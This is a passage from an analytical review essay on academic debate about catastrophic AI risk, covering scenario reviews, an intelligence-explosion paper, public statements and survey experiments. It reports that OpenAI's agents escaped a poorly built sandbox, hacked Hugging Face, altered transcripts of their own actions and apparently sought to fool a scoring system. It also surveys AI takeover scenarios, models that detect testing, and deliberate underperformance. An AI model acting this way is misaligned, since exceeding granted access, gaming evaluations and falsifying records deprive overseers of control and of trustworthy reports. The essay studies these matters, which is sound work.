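Line-by-line approval is slow, and a government can use it to weaken a sentence it dislikes. But a government that has approved a text finds it hard to dismiss later, a benefit that neither AI review can offer. If the United States had needed to approve either AI report, it might have blocked or diluted it. Because its approval was not required, both reports exist in full, but the United States is free to ignore them.

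Reviews of AI risk differ most from the IPCC's in the research they draw on. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science drew on more than 14,000 papers, and scientists could check climate models against decades of measured temperatures. Research on global catastrophes is much younger. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first systematic analysis of the field's publications, although the field has grown considerably over two decades. On AI, a reviewer may have only one experiment on a given behaviour, done with a model that its developer has since replaced. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difficulties of self-replication with results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, neither of which was a leading model by the time of publication. Agreement among climate scientists usually rests on many independent measurements,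 but agreement among AI reviewers often rests on a handful of studies, which limits how much it should reassure or alarm anyone.

### Systematic reviews

The *International AI Safety Report* relies on its writers' judgement to select studies, whereas researchers doing a systematic review set the search terms and inclusion rules beforehand and record which documents they exclude. Others can then repeat the search and check whether the reviewers left out inconvenient work.

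*The AI risk repository* (2024), the MIT catalogue that supplied the Delphi panel's risks, illustrates this process. The team collected 17,288 records and used software that learned from the reviewers' choices to put those most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after screening 7,945, when they seemed unlikely to find more relevant records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

Only 21 of the 43 came from the database search. Another 13 came from the references of relevant documents or from later works that cited them, and experts suggested the remaining nine. More than half of the material therefore depended on citations and on which experts the team asked. This is common in a field that publishes much of its work as reports and blog posts, but it means that a research community's habits still influence a review that uses a formal search. Experts kept sending suggestions after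 the original search, and 31 of the 122 they sent up to December 2025 met the criteria.

The team found that only 7% of the frameworks it collected mentioned risks from several AI agents interacting. The Hugging Face attack came a few months later. How often authors mention a danger reflects how much attention they pay to it, which can lag behind events.

### Ninety-five ways to an existential catastrophe

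In 2026, researchers applied the systematic method to the most extreme outcomes. They screened 3,184 documents and kept 58 that describe at least one complete path to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia, according to RBC-Ukraine, a news agency. The co-authors include Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a research group that also worked on the Delphi study. The team extracted 95 scenarios and sorted them into eight families, which fall under three headings:

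- AI gradually or suddenly takes control of the future. A single uncontrolled system may seize power, or several independent systems, or a coordinated group of them, or people may hand over authority bit by bit.
- A few people gain lasting power, through a totalitarian regime supported by AI or through extreme inequality after AI has displaced workers.
- AI makes people more destructive, by helping them to invent something lethal or by automating war.

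The review appears to be the first stage of *Solving the Right Problem*, a project by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. The project has a preregistered protocol, and its organisers want researchers to agree on how AI could cause such a catastrophe. Researchers currently disagree, as the Existential Risk Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations* explains. Some expect an AI system to improve itself and take over, while others expect humans to lose influence slowly, as Kulveit describes.

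The 95 scenarios should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence that a catastrophe is coming. The researchers themselves warn that the number of scenarios in a family does not indicate its probability. Suppose one family contains 40 scenarios, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening, and another contains a single scenario with a 1-in-100 chance. The chance that any scenario in the large family happens is at most 0.04%, so the single scenario is at least 25 times as likely.

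The count also depends on how finely an author separates one scenario from another. A takeover that begins with a cyberattack on a bank and one that begins with an attack on a power company's computers could count as two scenarios or one. Splitting them adds to the total without making either more likely. Thorstad raised the same difficulty about the power-seeking theorems, where the number of dangerous goals depends on how a modeller divides up the world.

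A review can also count one influential idea several times if its sources include authors who borrowed it. The sources for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), for example, include Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, *Gradual Disempowerment* and the first *International AI Safety Report*, which is itself a review of other people's research.

The choice of documents also biases the list. The project's organisers drew their first candidates from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish, and looked for works that describe a catastrophe. An author who argues that AI will remain controllable has no scenario to contribute. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead classifies the ways humanity could survive. It starts from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity, and defines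 a survival story as one in which at least one of these two claims is false. This list is just as unsuitable for calculating odds, but people who read only about catastrophes will find it harder to imagine what could prevent them.

A list of scenarios is still useful because the researchers set out a chain of events for each family of scenarios, which lets specialists judge whether each link is realistic and what an early sign of it would be. The research institute RAND did something similar for nuclear war in 2025. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that RAND concluded AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of the safeguards in command systems. RAND added that this could change if a state gave AI a part in launch decisions or an AI system gained unauthorised access. That conclusion is more useful to a defence ministry than the number of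 authors who have written about nuclear war, because it identifies the link in the chain that the ministry has to protect.

### How far to trust the reviewers

The choice of authors is the most obvious weakness of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio has warned publicly about AI for years. His team lists AI that does not act as an agent as one promising way to prevent loss of control, and his nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build such AI. The British institute that provides much of the secretariat also produced some of the evidence, including the results on self-replication. Five of the 30 civil-society organisations that reviewed the draft employ someone who helped write it.

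The report discloses these affiliations at the front. The field is also small enough that people with no stake in it would often lack the knowledge to judge it. The advisers disagree with one another. They include Hinton and Russell, who take extinction seriously, and Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts survey. The writing group included Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. With this range of views, an obviously one-sided claim is unlikely to have gone unchallenged, but the team didn't publish the comments and its replies, so readers can't see which objections the writers rejected.

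Preprints and company documents are harder to exclude. Bengio and colleagues cite the developers' own accounts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, alongside work by outsiders, to show that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Admitting only peer-reviewed papers would have excluded much of what was known about those models, and the remaining papers would often have concerned older ones. But developers decide which tests to run and which results to publish, and reviewers who repeat the findings can't check them. Citing company documents in an official report may also give them more credibility than they deserve.

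Academic papers need scrutiny too, because an argument can rest on assumptions that its author never states. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, of the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, review the tacit assumptions behind predictions of existential risk from AI. A review that only collects and sorts claims can repeat such assumptions without examining them. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the risks in the academic literature into 13 categories and states that it doesn't evaluate whether they are plausible. This is a legitimate way to survey a debate, as long as nobody later cites the survey as proof that the risks are plausible.

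Pressure towards consensus could distort a review in either direction. Forty people who must broadly agree on a text may settle for uncontroversial sentences, dropping a well-founded warning as readily as an exaggerated one. Bengio and colleagues avoid some of this by reporting disagreement instead of resolving it, but the result is vague, because "some experts" could mean half the field or a twentieth of it. They could cite survey figures, as they already do for forecasts of capabilities. These would show how opinion divides, but the answers depend so much on the wording and the sample that readers could take the figures to be more reliable than they are.

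## The positions academics take and what divides them

The writers of official reviews report that some experts fear losing control of AI and others don't, but they say little about the reasons. Academics who write about catastrophic risk hold roughly five positions:

- Loss of control is a serious danger in the near future (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell).
- People may lose control gradually, without any AI takeover (Jan Kulveit, David Krueger, David Duvenaud).
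- AI is a normal technology that society will adopt slowly and can learn to manage (Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor).
- Talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and helps AI companies (Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender).
- Today's methods will not produce systems that powerful (Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell).

Some academics hold more than one of these positions. Krueger, for example, joined Bengio, Hinton and Russell in a 2024 warning in *Science* about extreme risks from AI.

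Field surveyed 111 experts and found a simpler divide. Those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Those who expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Supporters of the gradual position fit neither group, because they expect trouble even from AI that does what its owners want.

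### Loss of control as a near-term danger

In 2014, Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark of MIT wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the passage. Bengio and Hinton now argue that whether AI can be controlled could become an urgent question within a few years.

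Both men fear that developers are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to supervise it. Nobody has a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and the two men write in a paper with Chan and others that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. If AI takes over the research that produces its successors, people will have fewer chances to notice a fault and may lose the expertise to fix it. A system with the wrong goals could also corrupt the training of the next one.

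The Hugging Face attack is their best real-world example, especially because OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, blames the people who set up the test. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, "leaky and horribly designed". According to Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, Tegmark and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disagreed in a filmed debate about whether the breakout was rogue AI or human error.

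Better isolation would probably have stopped the attack, so LeCun has a point about the sandboxes. His claim that the agents did as they were told is less convincing, because nobody told them to hack another company or alter their transcripts. People who fear loss of control can reply that human error is part of the danger. A more capable system would need fewer mistakes from its operators to escape. But the attack is not evidence that AI systems seek lasting power, since the outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to fool a scoring system.

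### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors published their case that AI progress could soon speed up dramatically. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who both signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Seven of the 22 authors had already signed the 2024 warning in *Science*.

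Chan and colleagues claim that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They argue that this could trigger an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because developers can use an improved AI system almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of construction and manufacturing. Their evidence includes Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

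They also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one working day:

10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers.

Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who do this work now. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. OpenAI would also have to stop serving customers to use all of this capacity for research.

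The date of mid-2028 comes from METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, in terms of the time a human expert would need. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extend the faster trend and arrive at projects of several months by mid-2028, a result they call tentative. It depends heavily on the doubling time. If AI could complete eight-hour tasks in mid-2026, then two years later it could complete tasks of

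8 × 2^(24/3) = 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work, with a doubling every three months, or

8 × 2^(24/7) ≈ 86 hours, about two weeks, with a doubling every seven months.

Four things could slow or prevent an explosion even if AI automates most of the research.

| Possible brake | State of the evidence, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Each further advance takes more research than the last | Central estimates suggest this would not stop an explosion, but the data are limited |
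| Experiments need computing power, and training needs data | Mixed. An explosion seems impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs |
| Some tasks may resist automation | Fast automation elsewhere could make up for them in theory, but nobody has data on which tasks these are |
| Some steps take time, such as training runs of three months or more | No direct evidence on how much they would matter |

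For the first of these, Chan and colleagues use a model from economics. *A* stands for the quality of AI software. After full automation, the size of the research workforce grows in proportion to *A*, and software improves at the rate

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β).

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much a larger workforce adds to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is above 1. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, using past data from three areas of AI research. Each doubling of *A* then makes progress 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31 times faster. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress will be ten times faster after about 17 months.

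A small change in the inputs reverses the result. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. The data don't exclude this, because the 90% credible intervals for *r* include values below 1 in two of the three areas. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power grew quickly, which could have caused some of the progress credited to software.

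Other theoretical work points in both directions. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), finds that the most extreme growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that the time needed for each round of improvement matters a great deal. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes two feedback loops that can offset diminishing returns. Advances in one area of research help other areas, and higher output pays for more research. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek worked on both this study and the September paper, so the study is not independent support for that paper.

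Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion. They also accept that AI might surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses them in general, and that even superhuman systems would have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains. Their paper shows that an intelligence explosion is consistent with current evidence, but it can't show that one is likely, because some of the data needed to judge this is available only to AI companies and nobody has the rest.

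### Losing control gradually

Kulveit, Krueger, Duvenaud and their co-authors fear that ordinary people will slowly lose their influence as AI replaces their labour and judgement. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, described a similar danger in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). He compared AI to climate change as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" and said that it could happen without superintelligence if existing effects, such as mistrust and inequality, got worse.

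This position has two advantages: it doesn't rely on any theory about what goals AI systems will have, and the early steps it describes are easy to observe. In KPBS's *Could AI really lead to the end of humanity?*, Stuart Geiger, who studies AI ethics at the University of California, San Diego, said he worries less about AI seizing a nuclear power plant than about an operator who points a phone at the control panel and asks a chatbot what is going on.

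Another RAND researcher, Jonathan Welburn, objected at the same event. He could imagine a world in which the owners of AI hold all the wealth and make all the decisions, but he expected it to be temporary because people could still adopt better policies. Even so, he thought it might do harm for generations. Supporters of the gradual view would reply that people need influence to change policy and would be losing that influence. Chan and colleagues make the related argument that once AI performs key state functions, a ruler needs the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power.

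The gradual view is hard to test. People already depend on electricity and computers for almost everything, yet few would say they have lost control of their future. Without an agreed sign that dependence has become irreversible, both sides could look at the same country in 2040 and claim they were right.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but that this will take decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Hospitals and courts are likely to adopt AI slowly too, since mistakes there can do serious harm.

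Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They argue that a system can do serious damage only if it has access and authority, which people usually grant after it has proved itself on less important work. A system that interpreted its instructions in absurdly literal ways would fail at small jobs and would not be given important ones. They therefore recommend resilience, meaning stronger defences and a better ability to recover across society, rather than trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

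The worried side accepts some of this. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive, and they cite work that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote on unreliable agents.

But slow adoption by hospitals won't delay a company that uses AI to build better AI. Anthropic says the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Companies may not release their best research systems. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer on this, half expected companies to keep such systems for internal use and a fifth expected a public release.

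Kapoor's answer rests partly on the Princeton study he helped to lead, in which AI agents handled the engineering but lacked judgement. If judgement remains the limiting factor, AI research will also change more slowly than the share of code written by AI suggests. The study covered only two projects, however, so it gives some reason to doubt an intelligence explosion but is not strong evidence against one.

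Resilience should work better against some dangers than others. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer security, AI can help defenders as quickly as attackers. In biology, it might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

### Present harms and the interests of companies

In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), Chirag Shah of the University of Washington says Gebru warns that the big AI companies are creating a scare to distract people from the problems AI is causing now. He partly agrees with her. Bender, a linguist who wrote a well-known 2021 critique of large language models with Gebru and others, takes a similar view. As an example of these current problems, Shah mentions poorly tested AI that screens job and college applicants, in FOX 13 Seattle's *UW professor says real risk of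 artificial intelligence may already be here*. Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, adds surveillance, environmental damage and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries who help train models. She suggests in WUWM's *'AI doomers' and which risks they choose to highlight* that companies may prefer to discuss catastrophe.

The argument that existential risk is a distraction is older than the current wave of warnings. After the 2023 public statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from disinformation and military misuse. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, writes in the magazine *Undark* that companies could profit from treating AI as an existential threat, because doing so raises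 the status of the people closest to the technology and suggests the easier rules they would like.

A warning can be true even if the company giving it has a motive to do so, and Bengio and Russell have spent most of their careers at universities. It also isn't clear that companies benefit from the warnings. LeCun, who also thinks the danger is exaggerated, told Forlini that telling the public AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He and Calo can both be right about the commercial effect only if the warnings impress legislators but frighten customers.

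Critics like Gebru can answer that a sincere warning may still be convenient, because an executive testifying about extinction is not answering questions about labour conditions. This is a fair complaint about where attention goes, but it doesn't establish how much extinction deserves. Studies of public opinion can test whether one worry displaces the other.

Present harm and catastrophe are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. Geiger calls numerical forecasts of extinction a "science fiction story" and is far more concerned about authoritarians and oligarchs who use AI to exploit people. If their rule became permanent, it would count as a catastrophe under the Delphi panel's definition.

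### Doubts about today's methods

LeCun rejects an earlier step in the argument, the claim that the technology under discussion can become intelligent enough. In a Paris lecture in September 2026, he said that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). Such models learn mainly to predict the next word. He thinks they lack an understanding of the physical world and a lasting memory of experience, as The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports. He proposes instead a "world model", a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change.

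Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun against Bengio and Tegmark in a public debate in 2023. She has long warned that a model can score well on a test by exploiting shortcuts, without understanding the problem.

Many academics shared this doubt when Field surveyed them, before the 2026 results. Only 27% of his respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. On a five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 2.40, while the few safety researchers averaged 3.57.

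The newer results are mixed. An automated system has carried out a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper, and the paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that AI today mostly reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so if language models are already good at both, they might help researchers find the better method that LeCun is looking for, even if the models never reach human-level intelligence.

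He also has a financial interest in the answer. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models, which it says will be controllable and safe. If it succeeds in building them, his argument that AI isn't intelligent enough to be dangerous will no longer apply, and their safety will depend on whether the company is right about control.

### Five answers from one university

In September 2026 UW News asked five researchers at the University of Washington how alarming they found the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

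Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher, was somewhat alarmed by companies that run complex connected systems without standard safeguards. She thought the results would not surprise any security expert. Aylin Caliskan likewise said we should expect unforeseen problems by default when such systems can act on other systems.

Noah Smith, a computer scientist, wanted to know more about the experiment. "We've been told that the beast got out of the cage", he said, but not enough about the cage. He pointed to Anthropic's own analysis, which found that its models' behaviour depended heavily on their tools and access.

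Calo found the behaviour concerning but was suspicious of the timing. He wondered whether OpenAI wanted to make its systems look as scary as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted to seem relevant before Nvidia bought it. Shah agreed partly with Gebru and partly with Hinton, and said security failures could be more devastating than AI's other harms and might leave no time to react.

Nobody on this small panel dismissed the incidents or gave an answer that relied on an AI wanting to escape. Roesner's and Smith's answers suggest that researchers could narrow the dispute by repeating such tests with different permissions and safeguards and seeing how much of the behaviour remains.

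### The questions behind the disagreement

Academics disagree most visibly about how fast AI will improve, but this is not always the decisive disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept rapid progress in the laboratory and still expect slow change outside it. LeCun expects gradual progress across many fields, so he rules out the sudden appearance of an AI that could dominate humanity.

Academics also disagree about whether capability brings power. People can limit the power of even a very capable AI system if they decide what it may do. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against relying on such limits, because the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. Supporters of the gradual view think the limits won't help for long, since competition will push people to grant the access anyway.

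People who trust in adaptation also need early warnings. Small failures usually precede large ones, and companies tightened their safeguards after the summer of 2026. Chan and colleagues reply that normal policymaking would be too slow for an intelligence explosion, which might begin inside a company where outsiders can't see it. Even a visible warning isn't always enough, since OpenAI staff noticed message-board activity weeks before the attack.

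Finally, academics disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Geiger complains that people who predict extinction are often vague about how it would happen. Chan and colleagues think the stakes justify preparation even under great uncertainty. LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. The comparison only partly supports his position, because a manufacturer must satisfy a regulator that an airliner is safe before it carries passengers.

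More burdensome measures should require stronger evidence. Making companies report incidents, for example, takes less evidence to justify than halting development. This may be why people who disagree about the danger can agree on modest steps. Etzioni and Tegmark both reject corporate self-regulation and think AI systems should get only the access they need. Almost all the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency, though they were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them.

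The two sides also accept many of the same facts but draw different conclusions from them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes this split over the use of AI in AI research.

| Accepted fact | More worrying interpretation | Less worrying interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to build AI | A feedback loop is beginning | People are using better tools, as when spreadsheets replaced paper |
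| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | AI systems already get round limits that people set | The isolation was poor, and ordinary security would have worked |
| AI agents did the engineering for research papers but showed poor judgement | Newer models may soon overcome the last obstacle | Judgement is the hard part and may stay scarce |
| Further training changes how a model behaves | Training on a narrow task can make behaviour worse in unrelated areas | Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests |

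### Who has changed their mind

Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher who is not a university academic, has shown the clearest recent change of view. He had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk.

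Krueger was early among academics to change his mind about AI. In *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), he writes that before deep learning took off in 2012, he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He became worried after a jump in what AI could do, and by 2023 he was arguing that it is not crazy to worry that AI could kill everyone.

The shift is smaller at the University of Washington. *Experts From the University of Washington Say Fear Surrounding AI Technology Is Misplaced* (Bray, 2023) covered a public discussion in June 2023 in which Shah, Calo and Caliskan took part. Three years later, all three found something to worry about in the hacks. That does not necessarily mean they were wrong in 2023, since the hacks had not happened yet, and Shah still calls the idea that AI will kill us all "very far-fetched".

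Some sceptics have changed their expectations about capability without changing their view of the danger. Most of the Princeton co-authors who made a prediction, for example, had wrongly expected technical errors to stop the agents. LeCun acknowledges that language models have become very good at writing code, but told Forlini in autumn 2026 that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

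## How academics address the public and what effect it has

Academics who want to warn or reassure the public about AI sign joint statements and give interviews and public lectures. Researchers have measured how such warnings affect some of the people who read or hear them, but it is much harder to establish whether the warnings have changed public opinion as a whole.

### What the joint statements ask for

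The best-known joint statement on AI risk is a single sentence from May 2023. Its signatories urged the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. The table compares this statement with four others.

| Date | Demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause AI development for six months | Elon Musk, among others |
| May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
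| September 2025 | Agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 | More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and staff of the same three companies, but not the companies' heads |
| October 2025 | Stop building superintelligent AI until it is safe | More than 800 public figures |
| October 2026 | Keep AI models that can carry out cyberattacks off the internet at first, and create an international body to oversee containment | Several hundred scientists from 34 countries |

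The May 2023 sentence contains no probability, date, cause or remedy, which made it easy to sign. Researchers who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both sign it, and a company head could sign it without promising to do anything differently.

People who agree with such a sentence can still disagree widely about how likely catastrophe is. In March 2026 Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed people who came to hear Soares speak about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of the 89 people who completed both surveys agreed with the May 2023 sentence before the talk. But 57% put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40% or more, and 43% put it below 40%. At least 36% of respondents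 therefore agreed with the sentence while putting the chance below 40%, and at least 50% agreed while putting it at 40% or more.

More specific demands can lose supporters. Jackson (2025), in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, notes that Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had each backed one of the 2023 statements but did not join the call for binding red lines. Even so, the signatories did not specify where the lines should be, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Many of them had backed a 2024 statement that proposed some, such as bans on AI systems that copy themselves without human help or deliberately do badly on tests.

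The October 2025 statement united people who rarely agree. Gadget Review's *AI Godfathers Lead Global Revolt to Pause Superintelligence Before Humanity Loses Control* lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds former members of the US Congress and three members of the European Parliament. The signatories may all oppose superintelligence but fear different things about it, and they would still have to agree on how much safety is enough.

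The signatories of the October 2026 letter made more practical demands. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that they want developers to disconnect cyber-capable models from outside networks by default. An international body would then develop standards for connecting them more safely. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public. Scientists had proposed an international body in September 2024, but only as a long-term goal, according to Fortune (2024).

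A person can support the letter without believing that AI will seek power. Its signatories warn of damage to critical infrastructure and attribute recent breaches partly to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports. Yann LeCun has made a similar complaint about badly designed test environments, but according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he did not sign the letter.

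News reports give different numbers of signatories for the letter. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* mentions more than 200, CNA about 400 and dpa-AFX 463, while InfoCom counted 499 by 19 October. These numbers don't measure how many researchers agree with the letter, because nobody knows how many read it and declined to sign. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 authors for its latest survey. Even if all 499 signatories were among them, they would make up only 2.5% of that group.

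### Personal probabilities in the press

Journalists often ask academics for their own probability of disaster. Such a figure means little without a defined event and time period, and public warnings often lack at least one of these. The table shows four warnings that Geoffrey Hinton gave or signed.

| Date | Occasion | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement | Human extinction | None | None |
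| September 2025 | Call for red lines | Meaningful human control becomes increasingly difficult | "The coming years" | None |
| September 2026 | Interview | Human extinction | Ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| October 2026 | Letter on containment | More damaging attacks by AI models on critical infrastructure | None | None, but the signatories say this will happen without immediate changes |

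Only the interview includes a probability, so these warnings can't show whether Hinton has become more or less worried about extinction. The first and third warnings are both about extinction, but the first gives no probability or timeframe. The other two describe things that could happen without humans going extinct.

Two numbers can also mislead if they cover different periods. Suppose an academic says one year that the chance of extinction is 20% within 30 years, and the next year that it is 10% within ten years. The estimate seems to have halved. But if the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk per decade adds up over 30 years to

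1 − (1 − 0.10)³ ≈ 0.27, or 27%.

The academic has become more worried. This conversion is only a rough check because it assumes a constant risk, which is unlikely, but it is better than comparing the two percentages directly. Newspaper readers often can't make this check. For example, the L.A. Times headline "Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?" gives a probability and an event but no date.

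The term p(doom) adds to the confusion because writers use it for different things. Field uses it for one person's estimate, while Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, apply it to the 5% median from a survey of machine-learning researchers. Someone who reads that "p(doom) is 5%" may therefore not know whether the figure is one person's estimate or the median for a large group.

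Academics can also oversimplify in the reassuring direction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". But the survey, the London one, asked researchers only for their greatest worry, so it can't show that they are unconcerned about extinction.

### What warnings do to the people who hear them

Critics of existential warnings often argue that such warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

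Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious these would be.

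The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential threats differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
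| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made participants see AI as somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first experiment, the headlines also made them see it as more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distracting them from that harm. In the third experiment, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, including participants who had read about the end of humanity.

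Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi looked for it again in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement, but the rating rose slightly. The result implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

The experiments are good evidence that five alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Years of alarming coverage might have a different effect.

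Distraction could also happen inside institutions. Ministers have limited budgets and newspapers have limited space, so attention to one danger can displace attention to another even if no reader's opinion changes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

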